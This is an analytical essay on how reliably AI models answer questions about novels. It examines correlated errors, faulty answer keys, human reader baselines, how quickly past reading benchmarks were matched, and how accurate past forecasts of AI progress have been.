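Errors about a novel tend to occur together, but these calculations treat them as independent. A model that overlooks the power cut in *The Lock-Keeper* will wrongly accept Arden's alibi. It may then also give wrong answers about whether he has anything to hide and whether he told Inspector Keel the truth.

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine novels out of ten but gets only 80% right on the tenth, perhaps because the narrator is lying. Its average is still 98%, but its chance of answering all 50 questions correctly on a randomly chosen novel is about 90%, rather than the 36% it would be if mistakes were spread evenly. On the tenth novel, it will make about ten mistakes. When mistakes cluster like this, a model is more likely to pass a test on one book, but the pass is weaker evidence of how it will do on the next.

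Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If a test has *m* questions per book and the errors within a book have a correlation of ρ, the test carries only as much information as the total number of questions divided by

1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

*GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, uses the same formula, which is due to the statistician Leslie Kish. With an illustrative correlation of 0.1, 300 questions split evenly across 6 novels are equivalent to about 51 independent questions, and a perfect score would rule out only error rates above about 6%. Split evenly across 60 novels, they are equivalent to about 214. If a model makes no mistakes, its results can't be used to estimate the correlation, so the tester has to assume a value.

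*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on two popular tests to account for groups of related questions, and found that they could be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so at three times the usual error, 300 related questions give only as much precision as about 33 independent ones.

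Errors can also cluster by type of question. Vendrow and colleagues gave models a paragraph and asked which of two events happened second. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. Those models are old, but a flaw like that would ruin a model's answers about the order of events in a novel while hardly affecting its answers about motives.

### What happens when testers repeat and reword

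In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models short factual and mathematical questions in several wordings. They turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so any change came from the wording. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points. But for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings.

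That 23% somewhat overstates how often a right answer became a wrong one. On the factual questions, the researchers also counted switches between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-3.5's result changed on 22% of the questions in one set, although it had originally answered only 9% of them correctly. Human checkers also judged that between 2% and 8% of the rewordings, depending on the set, did not mean exactly the same thing as the original question.

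GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of school mathematics problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average across all the wordings. When Faghih and colleagues took its most common answer to each problem, the score rose to 93.6%. It could solve nearly all of the problems, but it did not solve them every time.

None of these models is current, and none of the questions involved a long text. The effect could be larger for novels, since the models Chroma tested had more trouble finding an answer in a long text when the question used different words from the text.

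The best recent evidence on consistency is a test in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published on 24 November 2026. The test has 544 short questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of one original question and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of 85.8% of families.

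In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families of easy questions. It passed 92%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families, as in the example of the ten novels. In the families it failed, it got an average of between four and five of the 16 answers wrong.

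The 86% does not carry over to novels, because most of the errors were visual and questions about a novel's text don't test vision. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the questions include an image, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to faulty visual perception, such as miscounting objects. If the same share applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, its error rate on the questions without images is at most about 1.4%. Longer reasoning also helped the models much more with text than with images. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had missed in four tries, so the questions are harder for machines than typical easy ones.

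On the other hand, the questions are very short, and a model that sometimes makes mistakes on a short text has more chances to make them on 130,000 tokens. The test is good evidence that the best models of late 2026 are still inconsistent on some easy tasks, but it can't provide an error rate for novels. Measuring that rate would require a similar test on whole books, with each question asked in several wordings and in several separate runs. NoCha's pairs of claims are a small step toward such a test.

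The models look better when compared with people on the same exam. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt at the original questions, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of four raters got right. The share of families with 16 correct answers cannot exceed the average on a single attempt, so if the raters did about as well on the variants, they would have passed fewer families than GPT-6.2 Astra.

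Studies disagree on whether consistency improves as models become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years on tasks such as using software tools, and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose a lot. Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models were also more reliable. The findings differ partly because the two groups define reliability differently. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure it separately from accuracy, while Vendrow and colleagues count errors. The error count matters more for questions about a novel, because Rabanser and colleagues mark a model down for taking a different route to the answer each time, and a reader doesn't mind that.

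### Faulty keys and fallible markers

A test can't show that a model is right 99% of the time if 5% of its answer key is wrong. Vendrow and colleagues checked 750 questions from three well-known reading comprehension tests, HotPotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. They threw out 193 as badly written and corrected the answers to another 16, so more than a quarter were faulty. These faults caused between 77% and 91% of the models' apparent errors on the three tests.

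OpenAI's o1, on its high setting, made five mistakes on the 557 questions that were left, an error rate of 0.9%. The best models of January 2025 were already close to reliable on clear questions about short passages, though they scored much worse on the uncorrected tests. Flawed questions could also explain some low scores on novels.

For novels, errors in the answer key make the strict standards very hard to meet. At SagaScale's rate of about five faulty questions in 100, a perfect reader would have only an 8% chance of having 50 answers in a row marked correct. Even with one faulty question in 100, the chance of having 300 in a row marked correct would be only about 5%.

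Automatic markers add their own mistakes, in both directions. Suppose a marker rejects a share *r* of right answers and accepts a share *w* of wrong ones. A model with true accuracy *a* will then appear to score

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

If the marker rejects 2% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a model that is right 99.5% of the time will score 97.6%, and even a perfect model would score only 98%. Accepting wrong answers raises an error-prone model's score, which could happen under Saifullah and colleagues' lenient word-matching rule.

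Replacing the automatic marker with people may not solve the problem. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence on human graders going back to 1912, when teachers marking identical exam papers gave grades dozens of points apart. In a more recent study, 28 people graded programming work using the same criteria. They hardly agreed with one another, and individuals gave different grades when they marked the same work again. In British clinical examinations for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

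Those graders were judging quality, which is much harder than deciding whether an answer about Arden's television is right. Their record is more worrying for questions such as whether Keel's choice was merciful, and for any panel judging whether a system's answers were good enough overall.

A tester can reduce both kinds of error without marking everything by hand. Vendrow and colleagues looked only at questions that at least one model had got wrong according to the key. If a strong model's answers differ from the key on 10 questions out of 300, someone who knows the book can settle them in an afternoon. The tester also needs to check a sample of the answers that match the key, since the answer and the key may both be wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on allowing for an imperfect AI judge when certifying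 that a failure rate is below a given limit.

### Readers who asked ChatGPT about a novel

In *The Savage Detectives VI*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, someone who teaches Roberto Bolaño's long novel describes asking the free version of ChatGPT ten questions about it. In the novel, the poets Ulises Lima and Arturo Belano look for a forgotten writer, Cesárea Tinajero, and dozens of narrators tell what became of the two poets.

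ChatGPT was good on themes, and the blogger found some of its ideas insightful and thought they would have been among the better contributions in class. It was much worse on what happens in the novel. It put a third character, García Madero, at a meeting he does not attend, and placed the last sighting of Lima in Europe instead of Mexico. It called the novel "oblique" about where in Africa Belano goes, although the book plainly names Angola and Liberia. It also contradicted itself, first describing García Madero as the one who ends in obscurity and later describing Lima as disappearing more completely than anyone else in the book.

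In an earlier post, the blogger's wife was halfway through the novel when she asked ChatGPT about a minor character, Heimito Künst. ChatGPT wrongly placed his imprisonment in Latin America and denied that he was the man Lima brings to a friend's apartment in Israel, although the book gives that man's name as Heimito. The conversation ran to more than 10,000 words, of which she wrote fewer than 300. At the end she asked whether ChatGPT had a copy of the book, and it said no.

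That admission makes the second trial weak evidence about reading. ChatGPT was answering from whatever it had learned about the novel in training or could find online, so this was a closed-book test. The first trial seems to have been one too, since the blogger didn't supply the text and ChatGPT described its answers as a synthesis of general knowledge and criticism. A system that draws more on criticism than on the book would probably be strong on themes and weak on events, as ChatGPT was. Neither post identifies the model, and a different one with the full text might have made few of these mistakes.

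Reports like these can't establish an error rate, even when the reader uploads the book. They usually cover one novel and one conversation. The reader chooses questions along the way, often pressing harder after a mistake, and people are more likely to write about a conversation that went badly or surprisingly well. For a useful trial, a reader would have to write the questions in advance, give the model the whole text, start a new conversation for each question, and publish every answer.

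The posts are still informative about how people use these systems. Many people who ask about a novel will not upload it, and ChatGPT did not begin by warning that it had no copy. It sounded as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The blogger caught the errors only because he had finished the book that week, and says he might otherwise have doubted his own memory. A reader who remembers the book less well needs to know which answers to distrust, and an average score doesn't identify them.

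### Which human standard is fair

The blogger compared ChatGPT to a student with a hazy recollection of the text. Research on memory suggests that this describes most people who have read a novel. *Different kinds of causality in event cognition* reanalyzes a study in which Doolen and Radvansky tested people on one of four novels they had read earlier, often in high school. The readers remembered a fair amount, but they remembered characters and activities better than when things happened, and the beginning better than later parts. They also had better memory for events that had more causes and consequences in the story. Their level of interest in the book made no difference.

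*Between the lines* tested memory for a coherent story and found that it dropped steeply at first, then declined slowly. *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* (Sacripante, Logie and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research which found that people remember the gist of a story more consistently than its details.

A person answering from memory would therefore be easy to beat on the questions that make a mystery hard, such as the one that depends on the grocer's freezer. A model with the whole book in its context window still has access to the relevant sentence, so beating people under those conditions would mostly show that the model doesn't have to remember the book.

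The fairer comparison is with someone who has read the whole novel and can look things up in it. Little data exists on how accurate such people are. The nearest figure is from NoCha, whose second readers agreed with 97.4% of the labels on true and false claims. At that rate, a reader would make about eight mistakes in 300 questions and, if errors were independent, would get 50 out of 50 right about 27% of the time. Some of the disagreements may have come from faulty labels, so careful readers could be somewhat more accurate than this.

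So no one has shown that ordinary readers can keep their error rate below 1%. It would be odd to call a system unreliable for making as many mistakes as a careful person with the book open. A reasonable test would use questions on which nearly all such readers agree, and require the system to at least match their accuracy across many novels and several wordings of each question.

A model that matches the human error rate might still not satisfy everyone, because its mistakes can be of a different kind. A person who gets two questions out of 50 wrong has probably mixed up two dates or forgotten a minor character. Suppose a model correctly answers 48 of 50 questions about *The Lock-Keeper*, including one about the brand of cough syrup, but its other two answers are that Arden killed Pask and that Keel never found out who did it. Few readers would accept that it had understood the book.

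## How quickly earlier reading tests were mastered

Scores on novels show how well models read when tested. To estimate how well they will read by the end of 2029, it helps to know how quickly AI systems matched people on earlier reading tests. The share of those tests on which they did so within a given time is a base rate, and the set of tests is its reference class. The base rate depends heavily on which tests are included and what counts as matching people.

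### SQuAD and its human score

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset was the best-known reading test of the late 2010s. In *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues collected more than 100,000 questions about short Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a phrase in the passage, so a system only has to select it. Answers are scored by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with a person's answer. Their first model scored 51.0, against 86.8 for people.

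Stanford's public leaderboard lists higher human scores, 82.3% for exact match and 91.2 for F1. Microsoft's r-net+ beat the exact-match score on 3 January 2018, 19 months after the test came out. Another Microsoft system, nlnet, beat the F1 score on 26 September 2018, after 27 months. A system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had already beaten the original human score of 86.8 in November 2017, after 17 months. The mastery time for this test therefore varies by ten months depending on which human score is used.

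All of these human scores came from workers who read hurriedly. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the scores measured how well one worker's answer matched other workers' answers. Workers were advised to finish five questions in two minutes and were paid $9 an hour, which comes to 24 seconds and six cents per question. The human score fell when two workers picked slightly different phrases, even if they understood the passage equally well.

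SQuAD 2.0 followed in 2018 and added over 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer. Its human score was stricter because it used the majority answer of about five people. Yet *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts the time to beat that score at 10 months. The system that beat it scored 0.02 points higher.

### RACE and SuperGLUE

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains almost 98,000 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. The passages average only about 320 words, but the questions are closer to what Marcus had in mind. In one passage, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman, saying that she can't afford the postage. Her explanation is false, like Tom Arden's alibi. The correct answer to why she returned the letter is that she already knew what it said, because her fiancé had put coded marks on the envelope. Lai and colleagues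 found that 59% of RACE questions need some reasoning, compared with about 21% for SQuAD.

On RACE, the best model in 2017 got 43%, and crowdworkers got 73.3%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Dual Co-Matching Network for Multi-choice Reading Comprehension*, say that their single model was the first to beat the crowdworkers, but their results table gives it 72.3%. The same table gives 73.5% for OCN, which combines several models and was published in March 2019, 23 months after RACE appeared.

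Many papers also quote a human "ceiling" of about 95% for RACE, which is the share of questions with a clear answer rather than a score anyone achieved. On the high-school questions, where the ceiling is 94.2%, the best system had reached 90.5% by the time of *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Claude 3 Opus scored 92.9% in Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Systems took two years to match hurried crowdworkers and almost seven to get close to the ceiling.

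SuperGLUE, from 2019, combines several short language tasks, only some of which are reading comprehension. Models overtook people on its predecessor, GLUE, in less than a year, even though its creators had called solving it "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". By April 2021, models also led SuperGLUE's leaderboard on average score, according to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). However, one of the top systems, Vega v2, beat people on only six of the ten scores listed in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* and did worse than them on the rest.

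### QuALITY and the tests on books

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced four-option questions designed so that a reader could not answer them by skimming. The question writers first read the whole text, which was about 5,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short story. Other people working under a tight time limit could answer only half of the questions. Without a time limit, people scored 93.5%, and 89.1% on a harder subset. The best model scored 55.4%. A model given the questions and options but no text scored 43.3%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so part of any QuALITY score comes from clues in the options.

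By September 2024 the best score on the QuALITY leaderboard was 83.1%. NYU MLL, the New York University group that created the test and keeps the leaderboard, has not updated it since. The leaderboard was already incomplete, because Anthropic tested the Claude 3 models on QuALITY in March 2024 and none is listed. QuALITY once attracted enough interest that Pang (2022) showed a conference audience a forecasting question about its hard subset. Forecasters went on to misjudge that question.

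The first table lists the tests on which systems have matched people.

| Test | Released | Human score | First system to match it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 91.2 F1 | nlnet, September 2018 | 27 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | May 2018 | 89.5 F1 | BERT + DAE + AoA, March 2019 | 10 |
| RACE | April 2017 | 73.3% | OCN, March 2019 | 23 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | Average over all tasks | Models on the leaderboard by April 2021 | 23 at most |

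The second lists the tests with no recorded match.

| Test | Released | Latest top score on record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | December 2017 | 76.6% on its cleaned version, November 2026 | Many older scores are for summaries, not books |
| QuALITY | December 2021 | 83.1%, September 2024 | Leaderboard no longer updated |
| NovelQA | March 2024 | 72.1% without answer options, November 2026 | Strongest current models not tested |
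| NoCha | June 2024 | 67.4% of pairs, February 2025 | No comparable score since |

All four matched tests use short texts, and all four unmatched ones use long texts. This could mean that long texts are much harder, or that researchers lost interest in publishing scores or were deterred by the cost of running long tests.

### How far the base rate moves

The share of tests matched depends mostly on what one does with the second table.

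| Treatment of the unmatched tests | Matched within three years | Matched within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Count all of them as still open | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Count only those old enough to judge | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Leaving out the unmatched tests is clearly wrong, because the rate would then reach 100% over a long enough period however hard the tests were. Counting all of them treats NovelQA and NoCha as failures too soon, since both are less than three years old. The last row avoids both mistakes. It treats QuALITY as five years old, which it will be later this month. The three-year and five-year figures are the same because every recorded match took less than three years.

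Even 67% is probably too low. The system that scored 83.1% on QuALITY was built on GPT-4o, and models have improved a great deal since 2024, so one has very likely passed 93.5% without anyone recording it. If that happened within five years, the five-year share is 5 of 6, or 83%.

On the other hand, the four successes are not independent. Two of them, on SQuAD 2.0 and RACE, came within weeks of each other from systems built on BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018. These systems had also trained on each test's own practice questions. RACE provides almost 88,000 of these, far more than anyone will have for a novel published last month. A small specialized system from 2020 scored 90.5% on RACE's high-school questions, while Gopher, a far larger general model from 2021 without that practice, scored 71.6%.

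### What studies of many tests add

Eight tests are a small sample, and they are on the list because people remember them. Larger studies of AI tests reduce this problem but measure something different.

Kiela and colleagues observe that machines once took decades to reach human scores and now routinely take a few years. Their evidence comes from popular tests, which researchers work hardest on. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a much wider range, with 3,765 tests of language and vision. Only half of the language tests had results from three or more dates, so nobody can say how fast systems improved on the rest.

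Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of top scores by shape. Scores kept rising in 43% of them, rose early and then flattened in 35%, and stalled for a while before jumping in 22%. A flat line can mean that systems have reached the ceiling, that the technology is stuck, or that researchers have moved on, and the curve alone doesn't show which. Because some histories stalled and then jumped, NovelQA's slow progress since 2024 is not strong evidence that progress will stay slow.

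Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language tests and call a test saturated when its top five models can no longer be told apart. If *s*₁ is the best score, *s*₅ the fifth best, and SE the standard error of the difference between them, their index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Of the 60 tests, 29 had high saturation, defined as an index of 0.7 or more. The share with high saturation was 42.9% for tests less than two years old and 54.5% for those over five, though the trend was not statistically significant.

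This can't be read as the share of tests on which models have matched people. Suppose the top five models score between 95% and 97% on a 100-question test. With the standard error that Akhtar and colleagues use, the index is about 0.95. If the same five models scored between 38% and 40%, the index would be about 0.99, even though they got most of the questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster of low scores does not mean models have solved the task.

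Among the 60 tests studied, those written by experts tended to last longer than others of the same age, which suggests that a reader-written test such as NoCha may last longer than most. Keeping test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the tests were private.

### The present pace

Mastery times from 2016 to 2021 may be out of date. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

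AI systems have mastered some tests quickly. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, 14 months later. A mathematics problem usually has one answer that a computer can check, so developers can train models on large numbers of practice problems. Questions about motives in a novel are harder to produce and mark. InfiniteBench is a closer comparison, and its top score on four-option questions about novels rose from 72% to 97% in about a year.

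The index also allows a rough estimate for NoCha. GPT-4o scores 128.8 on the index and got 44.2% of NoCha's pairs wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview scores 7 points higher, at 135.8, and got 32.6% wrong, which is about a quarter fewer errors. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5, a further rise of almost four times 7 points. If each 7-point gain again removed a quarter of the errors, it would get about 10% of pairs wrong. NoCha's second readers probably got 3% to 5% wrong. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the best model would reach that range between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028.

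Two models are far too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4o was tested only on books that fit in its context window. The true date could easily be a year or two earlier or later. Still, the estimate falls somewhat before the end of 2029, so models would not need to improve faster than they do now to match NoCha's readers by then.

### What a match with people was worth

Systems that had matched people on SQuAD did worse on text from sources other than Wikipedia. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote new questions in the same format. On new Wikipedia passages, they found no sign that years of reusing the test had inflated scores. But the systems' average F1 score fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while a strong human baseline barely changed. On NoCha, the models of 2024 did worse on fantasy than on historical novels, so a model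 that matches readers on historical novels could likewise do worse on fantasy.

In earlier work cited by Kiela and colleagues, Jia and Liang also fooled question-answering models by adding just one relevant sentence to a passage. Chroma's distractors had a similar effect on models from 2025.

Dynabench, a platform built by Kiela and colleagues, turns models' failures into new tests. People write questions for a current model and keep those it gets wrong, provided other people agree on the right answer. In an earlier test made this way, models had to decide whether one statement follows from another. Models that scored over 90% on older versions of the task scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds of this test.

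That gap partly reflects how the questions were chosen. By the later rounds, writers were fooling the model less than one time in ten, so the model scores far lower on a test made only of their successes than it would on ordinary questions. Anyone who wants to show that a model can't read novels could collect failures in the same way. A deliberately harder test does not always take longer to master, since models mastered SQuAD 2.0 faster than SQuAD 1.1.

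The longest delay came after systems had matched people. In July 2021, almost three years after nlnet's win, the best system on SQuAD 1.1 still missed the exact phrase on 9% of questions, though many of those misses were probably faults in the answer key. In early 2025, after Vendrow and colleagues had removed faulty questions from SQuAD 2.0 and two similar tests, o1's error rate was 0.9%. This was nearly six years after a system first matched people on SQuAD 2.0. An earlier model may have been as accurate, but there is no record of one. If novels followed the same timetable, a system that matched readers in 2027 would become reliable in about 2033. Progress is faster now, so the delay should be shorter, but nobody knows by how much.

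### Which reference class fits

By the end of 2029, NovelQA and NoCha will each be a little over five and a half years old, so the five-year shares are the relevant ones. With so few tests, the raw shares are too extreme. Four successes out of four should not imply certainty. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* cases as

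(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

| Reference class | What counts as success | Record | Probability before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched short reading tests only | Human average | 4 of 4 | 83% |
| Reading tests old enough to judge | Human average | 4 of 6, or 5 of 6 with QuALITY | 63%, or 75% |
| All eight reading tests | Human average | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Tests on long texts only | Human average | 0 of 4 | 17% |
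| The 60 tests of Akhtar and colleagues | Top models tied | 43% to 55% by age | 43% to 55% |
| SQuAD 2.0 and RACE | Nearly flawless answers | 0 of 2 within five and a half years | 25% |

The table excludes recent fast cases such as FrontierMath because people cite them for their speed, so a reference class of such cases would predict success on any task.

Tests on long texts resemble the novel task most closely, but their 17% success rate mainly reflects missing scores, because it counts QuALITY and NoCha as failures even though no one has published a comparable result for a current model. Reading tests that are old enough to judge are the best reference class with a usable record. Their success rate for matching the average score of human readers is 63% to 75%, and the present pace of progress favors an estimate at the upper end of that range or somewhat higher.

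Marcus's standard is reliable answers, and the last row comes closest to it. Its 25% is probably too low, because it is based on two tests from a period when progress was slower, and AI systems may have mastered both earlier than the record shows. But only this row includes the years between matching people on average and getting nearly everything right. A strict reading of "reliably" therefore implies a chance well below the 63% to 75% for matching an average.

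## How accurate past forecasts of AI progress have been

Forecasting crowds give AI at least a 96% chance of passing Marcus's test on novels before 2030. How far to trust that number depends on how often confident forecasts about AI have been right. Well over a hundred forecast questions about AI have closed, including one about a reading test.

### A forecast about QuALITY

In *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, elifland (2022) asked how well AI would do by January 2025 on the hard questions in QuALITY, the four-option test on texts as long as a short story. The crowd forecast, from 36 people, was 80.6. The recorded result was 69.7, almost 11 points lower.

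SAT-style scoring takes off a third of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank. If a system answers every question and gets a share *a* right, its score is

*a* − (1 − *a*)/3 = (4*a* − 1)/3

Under the scoring used, guessing among four options earns zero on average. The forecast score of 80.6 corresponds to about 85% of answers right, and the actual score of 69.7 corresponds to 77.3%. People scored 85.4, or 89.1% right.

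The shortfall probably reflects an incomplete leaderboard rather than the models' ability. The recorded result matches the top entry, 83.1%, on the leaderboard that Pang and colleagues keep, which lists none of the Claude 3 models. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reported in March 2024 that Claude 3 Opus scored 90.5% on the full test.

Anthropic gave no figure for Claude 3 Opus on the hard questions, but one can be estimated from the leaderboard. The top two systems made about 1.35 times as many errors on the hard questions as on the whole test, and people made about 1.7 times as many. If the ratio for Claude 3 Opus was in that range, its SAT-style score was between 79 and 83. The crowd would then have been about right on what models could do, nine months before the deadline, but wrong about what the leaderboard would show. If the crowd's forecast was still 80.6 shortly before the question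 closed, few of the 36 forecasters can have looked at the leaderboard.

The same thing could happen with a second Metaculus question that has the same wording. Users forecast a best score of 97 by January 2030. Only 11 of them have answered, but 97 is a reasonable guess about how well the models will do. If Metaculus settles the question from the same leaderboard and nobody updates the leaderboard, the answer will be 69.7 again.

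### Benchmark scores have often beaten the forecasts

In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted AI systems' scores on tests. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was so high that they had given it very little probability.

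Some forecasters did better in the contest for 2023. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, and the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell at the 66th. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated over the two years, while the superforecasters, who forecast on a rival site, kept underestimating progress. This is mildly reassuring about Metaculus, but the evidence comes from very few tests.

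The 169 participants in a larger 2022 tournament were either superforecasters or experts in AI, climate and other fields. The table shows the probability they gave to what later happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
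| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

QuALITY counts here as a test on which AI did better than expected, whereas on Metaculus it did worse than expected. These forecasters may have expected less, or the organizers may have taken the top score from a different source.

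The Olympiad is the most troubling case for anyone who relies on confident forecasts. Superforecasters were almost 98% sure that AI would not reach gold level so soon, but it did. This is a reason to doubt that a group can tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance in this field. They underestimated AI, so the case is no reason to think that the crowd overestimates it on novels. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't just pessimistic about technology in general.

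Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still less accurate than the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, the rough trend for NoCha, which would have models matching its human readers in 2027 or 2028, deserves some weight alongside the crowd's forecast.

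### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, commissioned 111 forecast questions about AI in 2019, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked for bias by finding where each true value fell within the crowd's forecast. If a crowd has no bias, about half of the true values land above its median and about a tenth land in each tenth of its probability distribution.

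Taken together, the 69 results fit that pattern because errors in opposite directions canceled out. The crowd underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, by an amount that could be chance.

This matters for novels because the question could belong to either group. If a tester settles it with a fixed set of questions and an answer key, it resembles a benchmark, and past crowds have been too cautious about benchmarks. If a judge has to decide whether a system is reliable in ordinary use, the record on benchmarks is a weaker guide. The other group is an odd collection, though, because, as Prieto points out, some of its questions were about supercomputers that do little AI work, and counts of new papers may depend on conference deadlines.

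The forecasts were not very accurate. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over the whole range would score zero, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below that. Accuracy was no worse on questions that took about two years to settle than on those that took less than one, and it did not improve with more forecasters, at least between 25 and 100.

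When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to be very wrong. The true value was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. In a well-calibrated forecast, it would be four times as likely to fall in the higher range. A crowd that errs this way will underestimate the chance of bad surprises. If it forecasts a 1% chance of failure on a yes-or-no question, the true chance may be several percent.

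An earlier, smaller tournament provides a little evidence on the other side. Forecasts on the 23 yes-or-no questions that had closed looked too close to 50%. Taken literally, Prieto's estimate implies that events forecast at 80% happened about 95% of the time. But the estimate was just about consistent with perfect calibration, and 23 questions are too few to tell us much about forecasts of 99%.

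### What forecasters expected of 2025

The most recent large set of forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the 421 respondents' answers with what happened. Most were fairly junior people with some background in AI, whom AI Digest had recruited through social media and its newsletter. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. One might expect such a group to overestimate progress.

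| Indicator | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
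| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the tests, the median forecast was almost exactly right twice, 7 points too high once, and clearly too low twice. The group underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. OpenAI also raised its own rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons sooner than the group expected. The group had given this a 30% chance.

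Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the true value. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, though only 58% did for revenue. That is decent calibration at 80% confidence, but it doesn't measure calibration at 99%.

Several of these results depended on how the questions were settled. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion risk, but OpenAI dropped the category, so the question had no answer. Most of OSWorld's tasks changed during the year, and Epoch AI raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and two strong new models had not been tested on them. The organizers had written careful rules for only a year ahead, while the questions about novels had to anticipate seven or eight years.

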